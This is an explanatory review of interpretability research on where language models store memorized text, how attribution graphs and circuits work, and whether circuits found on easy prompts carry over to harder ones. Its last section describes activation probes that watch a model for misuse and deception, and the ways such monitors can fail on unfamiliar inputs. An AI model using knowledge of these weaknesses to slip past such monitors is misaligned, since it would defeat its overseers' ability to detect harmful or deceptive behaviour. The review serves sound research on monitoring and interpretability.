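An early experiment on GPT2-XL compared stock phrases with facts using *causal tracing*. This method adds noise to part of a prompt, then restores the original activation at one position and layer at a time to see which restorations recover the answer. The relevant information reached the last position at around layers 7 to 13 of 48 for strings such as ".co.uk", layers 15 to 22 for English stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and layers 25 to 35 for facts such as the capital of Wales. The experiment used only about 40 prompts. The stock phrases also tended to be easier for the model, so the difference could partly reflect confidence.

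Dentan and colleagues later found that attention in the lower layers best identified guessable passages, while attention between neighbouring tokens in the last layers best identified other memorized passages. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about where memorization happens. One study linked memorization to an attention head in a low layer, but 54% of its passages were code, which is often guessable from its syntax.

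Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, applied the logit lens to models from six families. The probability of the next token rose slowly through the early layers and sharply in the late ones, whether or not the text was memorized, though memorized tokens reached higher probabilities. A difference in mechanism may therefore not show up in a layer-by-layer readout.

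### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

A different approach is to look at the weights. *Loss curvature* describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a small distance δ in some direction gives

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × δ²

Earlier work linked memorization to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can ruin a model's prediction of a memorized example. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) argues that the relationship reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts.

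Suppose a model handles 1,000 passages. One direction in its weights has a loss curvature of 1 on every passage. Another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorized passage and 0 on the rest. Moving 0.1 along the second direction raises the loss on the memorized passage by 0.5 nats, a hundred times as much as the same move along the first. Yet the second direction's curvature averaged over all the passages is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. Directions that look flat on average are therefore a good place to search for memorized text.

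To find them, Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, they collected the activations a entering it and the gradients g at its output over about 20 million tokens, and calculated the average of aaᵀ and of ggᵀ. If v_j and u_i are the eigenvectors of these two averages, with eigenvalues μ_j and λ_i, the matrix can be written as

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ,  with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

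The estimated curvature of each component is λ_i × μ_j. It is low if activations rarely point along v_j, or if the loss rarely responds to changes along u_i. The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest.

### What the edit removes

The researchers applied the edit to three of the 32 MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of each layer's three weight matrices. The model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On well-known historical quotes, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After editing with BalancedSubnet, a rival method that uses examples of memorized text to learn what to remove, the model still reproduced 6.0% of the passages and 60% of the quotes.

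The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on other text from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 0.18 nats in average loss. The next table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
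| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original but ended with 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. Accuracy in recalling facts hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies.

The edit seems to separate predictions by how widely the model uses the weights they depend on. This ordering doesn't follow loss. Memorized passages are among the easiest predictions and rare facts are often hard, but both depended on directions that few other inputs use. Common facts and logical reasoning depended more on shared directions.

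Merullo and colleagues say that the flat directions could contain precise calculation machinery that only arithmetic needs, so the model had not necessarily memorized its arithmetic. Curvature may also not be essential to the method. Deleting the components with the smallest singular values, which requires no gradients, worked about as well in the 7B model, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotes. In a 1B model, it left more of the quotes than the curvature edit did (39.6% against 27.7%). The researchers suggest that the two sets of directions may partly overlap.

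In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated this kind of curvature exactly for each layer of smaller networks. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which the classifier could learn only by memorizing. When they kept only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs stayed near its maximum but accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, they could not separate the two kinds of image this way, however many directions they kept.

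The result also depended on the data they used to calculate curvature. In a version with some mislabelled photographs, separation in one of the later layers was much clearer when they left them out of the calculation. Flatness always depends on the particular sample of data, so a skill that is rare in the sample will look flat even if the model has learned it as a general rule.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature is a good indicator of how much an image generator has memorized, but the curvature at a single image doesn't predict well how often the generator will copy that image. The paper measures how the loss curves as the input changes, not as the weights change.

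### Memorized wrong answers

The curvature edit suggests that a model can lose memorized text and keep most of its general abilities. But memorization may still depend on those abilities. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by training models on data that included answers no rule could produce. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the right answer is 7564). They also trained an eight-layer model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some false answers.

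Both models eventually memorized the false answers and still answered new questions correctly. On the corrupted sums, the first model initially gave the right answers, which it had never seen, and only later switched to the memorized ones. Even after the switch, it still computed the right answer before producing the memorized one. Just before the last layer, a logit-lens readout gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the last layer, those figures were roughly 0% and 100%.

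Du and colleagues then extracted circuits for both kinds of answer. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for correct answers was often a subset of the one for memorized answers. Some overlap is unsurprising, because the model has to read the same kind of question either way. In a more informative experiment, the researchers removed the information about Adam's mentor from the residual stream. The model has to identify the mentor to work out the correct answer, but not to recall a memorized one. Removing this information still made the memorized answer much less likely, although the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions.

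Memorized answers also depended on more of the input. In the sums, ablating attention heads that read the first digits badly damaged correct answers, since the model needs these digits to compute the first digit of the sum, but it damaged memorized answers less. Ablating heads that read the *second* digits damaged memorized answers about as much as ablating the first-digit heads did, but only mildly affected correct ones. So a memorized sum can have as low a loss as a correctly computed one while depending on more parts of the network.

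The change that produced the wrong answers was nevertheless quite specific. One neuron's activation on 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorized the wrong answer, 6108. Its activity on other sums remained broadly similar, though noisier. When the researchers put activations from before memorization back into the higher MLP layers, the model lost much of its ability to give memorized answers but still answered new sums correctly.

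These were small models trained from scratch, although a transformer with 0.5 billion parameters gave similar readouts on the sums. They had also memorized answers that contradict a rule. A memorized paragraph of English usually follows the rules of English, so the model has less to override.

### Why some passages need many copies

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied real passages that Pythia models had memorized. It compared recited passages, which had more than five copies in the training data, with recollected ones, which had at most five. Two control groups contained unmemorized passages with similar numbers of copies. Each of the four groups contained 32 passages.

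Their method divides the change in a passage's loss at a training step into contributions from each training sequence, from the optimizer's momentum and from weight decay. Each contribution has the form

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the passage's loss fastest. The update lowers the loss when alignment is positive and raises it when alignment is negative.

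In Pythia-1B, the alignment between a passage and an update from its own text was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. Memorized passages therefore gain more from each copy. Updates from other training text had a negative alignment with recited passages for most of training, especially in the lower layers, so the model kept losing part of what it had learned about them. For recollected passages, this alignment was close to zero. The researchers conclude that recited passages need many copies to make up for this loss, while recollected ones occupy directions that updates from other text do not affect.

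This can't be the whole explanation for recollection, because alignment with other text was also close to zero for the control passages. The researchers also had to simulate the updates, because the Pythia checkpoints don't include the optimizer's state, and their simulation left out momentum.

The findings also complicate the objection that recollection is not a separate mechanism. Two passages with different training histories can still produce similar attention patterns when the trained model reproduces them.

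To test whether they had found where the passages were stored, Eichin and colleagues set to zero the parameters that had contributed most to memorizing them. In Pythia-1B, zeroing one in 50,000 of the parameters outside the embeddings stopped the model from reproducing any of the 64 memorized passages exactly, but raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. They had selected these parameters using the same 64 passages, so the test doesn't show whether zeroing them would also stop the model from reproducing other memorized passages.

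Zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage, but raised the loss on control passages by about 0.25. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, the researchers found no single head with this effect.

### Narrow or broad

Removing one parameter in 50,000 can stop memorization, which suggests a narrow mechanism, but memorization can also depend on more connections than ordinary arithmetic does, which suggests a broad one. Much of this difference comes from the methods, which can give different but correct descriptions of the same mechanism. Suppose a recited token depends on 100 components that the model uses for all text and 5 that it uses only for this passage. Zeroing the 5 stops the recitation without affecting other text, so memorization looks narrow and separable. A circuit that reproduces the token needs all 105, so it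 looks broad and contains the circuit for ordinary text. Removing the 100 also stops the recitation, so memorization looks dependent on general machinery.

Comparing two similar contexts tends to make memorization seem to involve only a small part of the network, because the comparison cancels out whatever the contexts share. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, shortened the prompts for memorized Wikipedia passages until GPT-Neo-125M stopped reciting them. They then looked for the connections that determine whether the model follows the memorized text, and found that at most 5% of its connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Circuits for starting a recitation could also continue one, but circuits for continuing could not start one. This suggests that equally easy tokens may depend on different parts of the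 network, even within a single passage.

The usual test for memorization, which requires exact reproduction, also makes it look fragile. If an edit left each token with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of reproducing 32 in a row would be 0.9³², or about 3%. The edit would seem to have erased the passage although the model could still predict most of it. Merullo and colleagues also counted how many tokens would have to change to recover the original. After their edit, that number was about 70% of the length of the training passages, so the damage went well beyond an occasional wrong token. But when they shifted where the prompt began or ended, the average length of exact reproduction rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so the model still retained some of the text.

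Ablating heads suggests an answer between the two extremes. In Pythia-12B, Chen and colleagues listed the 20% of attention heads that mattered most for each memorized passage. Lists for passages from the same domain, such as code, overlapped by 68% on average, while lists for different domains overlapped by 15%, close to the 11% expected by chance. A few heads mattered in nearly every domain in most of the models they studied, and they suggest these heads serve memorization itself. However, they ablated heads only on memorized text, so the same heads could equally be needed for any text.

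Overall, the evidence suggests that models predict memorized text using the same mechanisms as for other text, with small, specific changes. This agrees with *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which had already described verbatim memorization as entangled with general language modelling.

### Equal loss and changes of wording

Suppose a model gives the next token a probability of 0.99 in a software licence, in a sentence about the capital of France and in a simple sum. The loss is 0.01 nats in all three cases. If someone rewords the prompt, the model may fail to continue the licence correctly but still name the capital. If someone changes a number in the sum, the model will adjust its answer if it learned the rule, but may not if it memorized the sum. We can't predict these outcomes from the loss on the original text.

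Loss also becomes a weaker sign of memorization in larger models, because they predict ordinary text better. Eichin and colleagues tried to identify the passages that Pythia models would memorize by the end of training, using measurements from step 10,000 of about 143,000. Using loss alone, they classified 84% of passages correctly in the 1B model and 77% in the 6.9B model. Adding sensitivity, update size and alignment raised these figures to 91% and 88%.

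Tests with reworded questions give mixed results. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models became less accurate on multiple-choice science questions when the questions were reworded without changing their meaning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models were more robust to rewording on mathematics problems. They typically solved more than 70% of the reworded problems in at least one of ten attempts, even when they wrote no new reasoning. But when the researchers changed the numbers, the models still gave the original answer in around 30% of cases. Rewording alone can miss this kind of memorization, because a model can match the reworded problem to the original and repeat the old answer, which is still correct.

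A model can also learn to recall memorized content from prompts that are worded differently. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes models that first memorized facts with an artificial token in place of a natural phrase. After further training on 50 of the facts per relation, using one ordinary phrasing, the models could also retrieve facts through phrasings absent from that training. How well a model recalls memorized text from a reworded prompt can therefore depend on what else it has learned, as well as on how it stored the text.

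## Circuit tracing: errors, and whether explanations of easy cases carry over

Circuit tracing tries to show how the parts of a network combine to produce one prediction. If hard predictions use more of the network, their circuits should be larger or leave more of the computation unexplained. Two kinds of study come close to testing this. One compares the circuit graphs for right and wrong reasoning steps, and the other checks whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another.

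### From activations to a graph

An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues build the copy with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which approximates the outputs of the MLP layers using a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

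For each prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they had in the real model, so features affect one another linearly. They also add a fixed correction at each layer and position for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and the corrections. The last are called *error nodes*. They influence later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the graph can't explain where they came from. An edge from node s to node t has the strength

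A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight connecting the two. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute strengths of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. To get a node's influence, they multiply the scaled strengths along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results for all the paths. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes.

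Suppose an output token receives 3 units from a feature and 1 from an error node, and the feature receives 2 units from a prompt token and 1 from another error node. The prompt token's influence is 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2. The two error nodes each have an influence of 1/4, so the graph traces half of the prediction back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this fraction the *replacement score*. Their *completeness score* tends to be higher, because nodes whose inputs are mostly explained count partially toward it. One of their example graphs had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

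### Where the graphs fail

A graph with few errors could still describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder learns to match the model's activations and may compute them differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the effect of ablating the first on the second (a rank correlation of 0.72). When they made the same changes in the copy and in the real model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

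Some of the clearest failures of circuit tracing are on easy prompts. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, since the method freezes attention patterns. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features that respond to the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

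Error nodes caused a different failure. The model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. The refusal may still have been an easy prediction. Engels and colleagues had similarly found that a token's loss is a poor predictor of the size of an SAE's reconstruction error.

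The graphs also include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognizes a name. If the model invents an answer because it wrongly suppressed these features, the graph omits the cause of the error unless the researchers already know to look for it.

### Graphs of wrong reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the shape of an attribution graph reveals a mistake. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems in writing, step by step, and built a graph at the last token of each step. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), prunes each graph and summarizes it with three groups of numbers:

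- overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the next-token prediction;
- properties of the nodes, such as how strongly features are active, which layers they are in and how much influence comes from error nodes;
- the shape of the graph, such as its density (the share of possible edges that it contains) and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts whether the step is correct. The researchers tested it on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. They discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct.

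| Task | Share of steps that were wrong | AUC of best other method | AUC of CRV | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

CRV did better than every other method tested, but it flags far too many correct steps to be a usable error detector. Among 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 would be wrong. To catch 11 of them, CRV would also flag around 370 correct steps.

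The comparison may also make CRV look better than it is. The best alternatives were fixed formulas based on the model's output scores, which couldn't be trained on labelled examples. The only trainable alternatives were probes on the model's activations, and their AUC was just 0.53 to 0.56. These were probably poor probes, because on two of the three tasks they worked best on the raw token embeddings, before the model had done any computation.

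The graph is also built at the last token of a step, when the model has already written any mistake, so it describes the computation that follows the mistake rather than the one that produced it. When the researchers built the graph just before the step began, the AUC fell to 0.69 for Boolean expressions and 0.86 for arithmetic but stayed at 0.70 for GSM8K. Some signs of an error are therefore present before the model writes the step, while others may come from the model processing what it has written.

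### Wrong steps and hard predictions

A wrong step may contain no hard predictions. In one example, a model evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then wrote that it would multiply 7 by the result and got 98. The product is correct, but the model should have added the other 7 first. Once it had written "Multiply", the rest of the step was probably easy to predict. It may also have been confident about "Multiply", in which case every token in the step had a low loss.

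CRV's results support this distinction. Simple measures of the model's confidence at the end of a step, such as entropy and the probability of the top token, separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.62.

In the multiplication example, the classifier flagged the incorrect step, and the researchers found that a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When they set the feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In a second example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct answer.

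These two cases show that individual features can change which operation the model uses, but they are weaker evidence that the classifier finds the causes of errors. A last-layer multiplication feature may just make the word "Multiply" more likely, so removing it could also stop the model from multiplying when it should. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such interventions succeed or what happens when they change other features.

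### Are the graphs of wrong steps more diffuse?

If mistakes came from more diffuse computation, we would expect their graphs to have more nodes, with influence spread more evenly among them. Zhao and colleagues found clear differences between right and wrong steps in several properties, including density and the total number of active features, but did not conclude that wrong steps are more diffuse.

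The number of active features is hard to interpret. Each transcoder keeps at most 128 features per token, so the total before pruning depends mostly on how much text the model has processed. Wrong steps could have more active features just because they occur in longer problems. But length can't fully explain CRV's advantage, which remained when the researchers looked separately at expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators.

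On arithmetic, removing the node properties, which describe the strength and location of particular features, lowered the classifier's AUC the most, from 0.92 to 0.88. Removing only the overall statistics lowered it to 0.90, and removing only the measures of shape, which describe the connections in the graph, lowered it to 0.91.

In a two-dimensional plot of all the measurements, the wrong steps lay in a dense area that also contained many correct ones. Some correct steps lay in a separate region with no wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many mistakes are near misses. This would fit the weaker-evidence hypothesis, although a two-dimensional plot can hide differences.

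Signs of error also varied between tasks. The table shows the AUC when the classifier trained on one task and was tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

A classifier trained on Boolean expressions did slightly worse than chance on word problems. This suggests that wrong steps don't always have more diffuse graphs, since the classifier should otherwise have transferred better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier's decision trees use fixed cut-offs. Suppose wrong steps have 20% more nodes than right ones in both tasks, but word problems have twice as many nodes overall. A cut-off learned on Boolean expressions would then label almost every step in a word problem as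 wrong.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, applied the method to computer programs written by Gemma 2 2B, with one graph per line of code. The AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while no other method exceeded 0.60. A classifier trained on one programming language reached an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.62 on another, which is close to chance, although the paper describes this transfer as robust.

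They also measured the total influence of error nodes relative to that of features. They expect this ratio to be high when the model relies on computation that the features can't explain, and they expect a greater risk of mistakes in those cases. The AUC doesn't test this, because the classifier can use the ratio whether it is higher or lower for mistakes, and combines it with many other measurements.

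The labels are another problem, because GPT-4o judged the code and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong. Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program, where the model has read more text and more features are active. The classifier could do fairly well just by recognizing late lines. If it did, we would expect its AUC to rise with program length, and it rose from about 0.80 to almost 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines.

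As in the arithmetic study, the researchers corrected an error by switching off one feature. The model had written a binary search that could loop forever because it set the upper limit to "mid" instead of "mid - 1". With the feature off, which they interpret as "greedy matching", the model wrote the correct line. One feature was enough to change the outcome in each of these examples, so at least some errors don't seem to depend on many scattered causes.

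### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

A more direct way to find out whether explanations carry over is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their circuits contain the 5% of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that contribute most to the right answer. They measure faithfulness as

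faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's, and "empty" means the whole circuit is switched off. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

The researchers created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, the subject matter or the complexity. For example, a sentence about who received an object could mention two people or three. They then tested the circuit for each variant on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was clearly less faithful than one found on the new variant.

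| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transferred | One transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who received an object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but about three quarters of all pairs come from the box task. The totals also combine changes in complexity with changes in wording and subject, so they don't show how often an easy-case circuit fails on a harder case.

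The largest drop the paper highlights is in the box task in Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for positions further apart also shared fewer connections. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. A circuit can therefore fail even when the instructions and type of answer are unchanged.

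Mixing easy and hard examples doesn't solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues combined addition with the box task, the method found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit contained parts of both mechanisms, which its high scores didn't reveal.

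Averaging can also hide a failure on hard cases. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the full model leads the empty circuit by 5 logits on the easy ones and 1 logit on the hard ones. A circuit that recovers 95% of the lead on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones has an overall faithfulness of (4.75 + 0.2) / 6, or about 0.83. It would pass the usual threshold of 0.8 while missing most of what the model does on hard prompts.

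Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by the connections that matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. This could show whether hard examples form their own group.

### Neurons and connections that recur

A circuit's failure on hard prompts is weak evidence that the model computes them differently if circuits already vary a lot between easy prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this variation across five models and six tasks. For each example, they took the 10% of units that mattered most as the circuit, then checked how many of those units were also in the circuits of at least half of the other examples.

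The median overlap was 89% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 4% when they were individual neurons. Whether circuits appear to transfer therefore depends on the size of the units. The larger units also recur across unrelated tasks. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. A circuit of heads and layers may therefore carry over to hard prompts only because those parts are necessary for nearly every task.

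The study's only comparison of easy and hard questions uses ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions. They were the only two tasks whose neuron-level circuits overlapped noticeably. This is mild evidence that the harder questions use some of the same neurons as the easier ones, although the two sets also share a format and subject, which could explain the overlap. The study can't show whether harder questions need more neurons, because it fixes every circuit at the same share of units.

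Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, varied difficulty more systematically. He gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems in which each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, he ranked the model's connections by how much they mattered. He then grouped combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6.

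The groups depended more on how the lengths of the two numbers compared than on the total number of digits. Problems that added a pair of two-digit numbers were in the same group as problems that added a pair of eight-digit numbers, while problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the correct answer stays the same.

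At a lower threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed a single group, so the circuits also had much in common. Sun measured the similarity of rankings rather than faithfulness, so we don't know how well a circuit for short sums would reproduce the model's behaviour on long ones. But his results suggest that circuits can change with the form of a problem as much as with its difficulty.

### Several circuits for the same prompts

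Differences between circuits are also hard to interpret because one set of prompts can have several good circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify who received an object. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. When the researchers kept either circuit and set every other connection to zero, GPT-2 always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. When they kept only the connections outside a circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

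Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three connections. None of the three was essential, because the search could find another good circuit without it. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many possible explanations of a behaviour, and that models may spread the computation over partly redundant mechanisms.

The test was fairly easy to pass, since a circuit only had to choose between two names and didn't have to reproduce the full distribution. A search through tens of thousands of connections might also assemble a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. A small overlap between circuits for easy and hard prompts is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. Li and Subramani found that two methods of identifying circuits, applied to the same task, gave an average overlap of only 0.23 for heads and layers, which is lower than the overlap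 between the circuits for the first and eighth boxes.

Circuit size depends on how much of the behaviour the circuit must reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for a single prompt to four different levels:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

The same thing happened with VPD, where a prediction needed 6 components under one test and 150 under a stricter one. A stricter test can even reverse a comparison between easy and hard predictions. Suppose an easy prediction gets 8 units from one component and 0.1 from each of 20 others, for a total of 10. A hard prediction also totals 10, with 1.9 units from each of five components and 0.1 from each of five others. To reach 80% of the total, the easy prediction needs one component and the hard one needs five. To reach 95%,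 the easy prediction needs 16 and the hard one still needs five. A study that uses a single threshold could therefore support or contradict the diffuse hypothesis, depending on the threshold.

### Different parts, same mechanism

A circuit is a list of components, and a mechanism is the procedure they carry out. Circuits with different components may still carry out the same mechanism on different inputs.

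For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 using one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. The second path includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. To find the last digit of 37 + 58, the model would need a different feature, but it could use the same procedure.

Transcoders can also split one function into many features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Individual features covered narrower situations, so two graphs could have no features in common even though both lead to "during" in much the same way.

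This reply weakens the case that failed transfers reveal new mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the circuits explain the harder cases. If the model uses different components to answer questions about the first box and the eighth, a circuit found on the first can't be used to predict what the model does on the eighth. To show that the procedure carries over, a researcher would have to describe it in more general terms and test that description on the harder prompts, for example by predicting how an intervention will change the answer.

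### Prompts the model gets right

Most circuit studies reveal little about hard cases because they use prompts the model can answer. Rai and colleagues tested each model only on tasks where its accuracy was reasonable, because they considered a circuit meaningful only for something the model does reliably. As described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues left wrong predictions out of their agreement test, and Michaud and colleagues looked for units of skill only among tokens the model predicted with low loss.

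This is sensible because the faithfulness formula divides by the full model's lead minus the empty circuit's lead. If the model barely prefers the right answer, this difference is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. With a full lead of 0.1 logits and an empty lead of 0, a circuit with a lead of 0.3 has a faithfulness of 3, and one with a lead of −0.1 has a faithfulness of −1. If the model prefers the wrong answer, a high score means the circuit reproduces the mistake.

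But if a method explains 90% of the behaviour on prompts the model answers correctly, we can't infer how much it would explain on prompts the model gets wrong. Case studies can also leave out prompts the method handles poorly. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on prompts where attention was not the interesting part of the computation, because their graphs are often uninformative when it is.

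Some studies are exceptions. Sun included all 64 combinations of digits, even those on which the model was less accurate. CRV deliberately included mistakes, and the study of memorized noise extracted circuits for answers that were wrong by design. To study hard predictions more generally, researchers could test how well a circuit reproduces the model's whole output distribution, using KL divergence instead of the right answer's lead. This would work whether the model was right, wrong or uncertain. Researchers would need to compare contexts at several levels of accuracy, because this kind of test may favour the diffuse hypothesis, as mentioned earlier.

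## Monitoring a model on unfamiliar inputs

Circuits found on easy prompts can fail on harder ones, and monitors that read a model's activations may have the same weakness. Developers use these monitors to catch misuse, deception and other problems while a model is running, so the monitors have to work on inputs nobody anticipated.

Monitoring a model on unfamiliar inputs involves two tasks. *Novelty detection* means recognizing that an input, or the model's processing of it, is unlike earlier examples. *Reading* the model means correctly detecting something specific, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, even when the input is unfamiliar. A tool can be good at one task and useless for the other. The SAE energy score described earlier picks out text with typos, but it doesn't show whether the model is doing anything harmful. A deception probe scores every input, but the score doesn't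 show whether the input resembles the probe's training data.

### How a probe works and why it might fail

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the usual method. Developers run labelled prompts through the model and record the activation vector x_j at each of the n tokens, at one layer near the middle. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a learned vector w, then takes the average:

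score = b + (1/n) × Σ w · x_j

A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores, without changing the model. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the system can intervene. This takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

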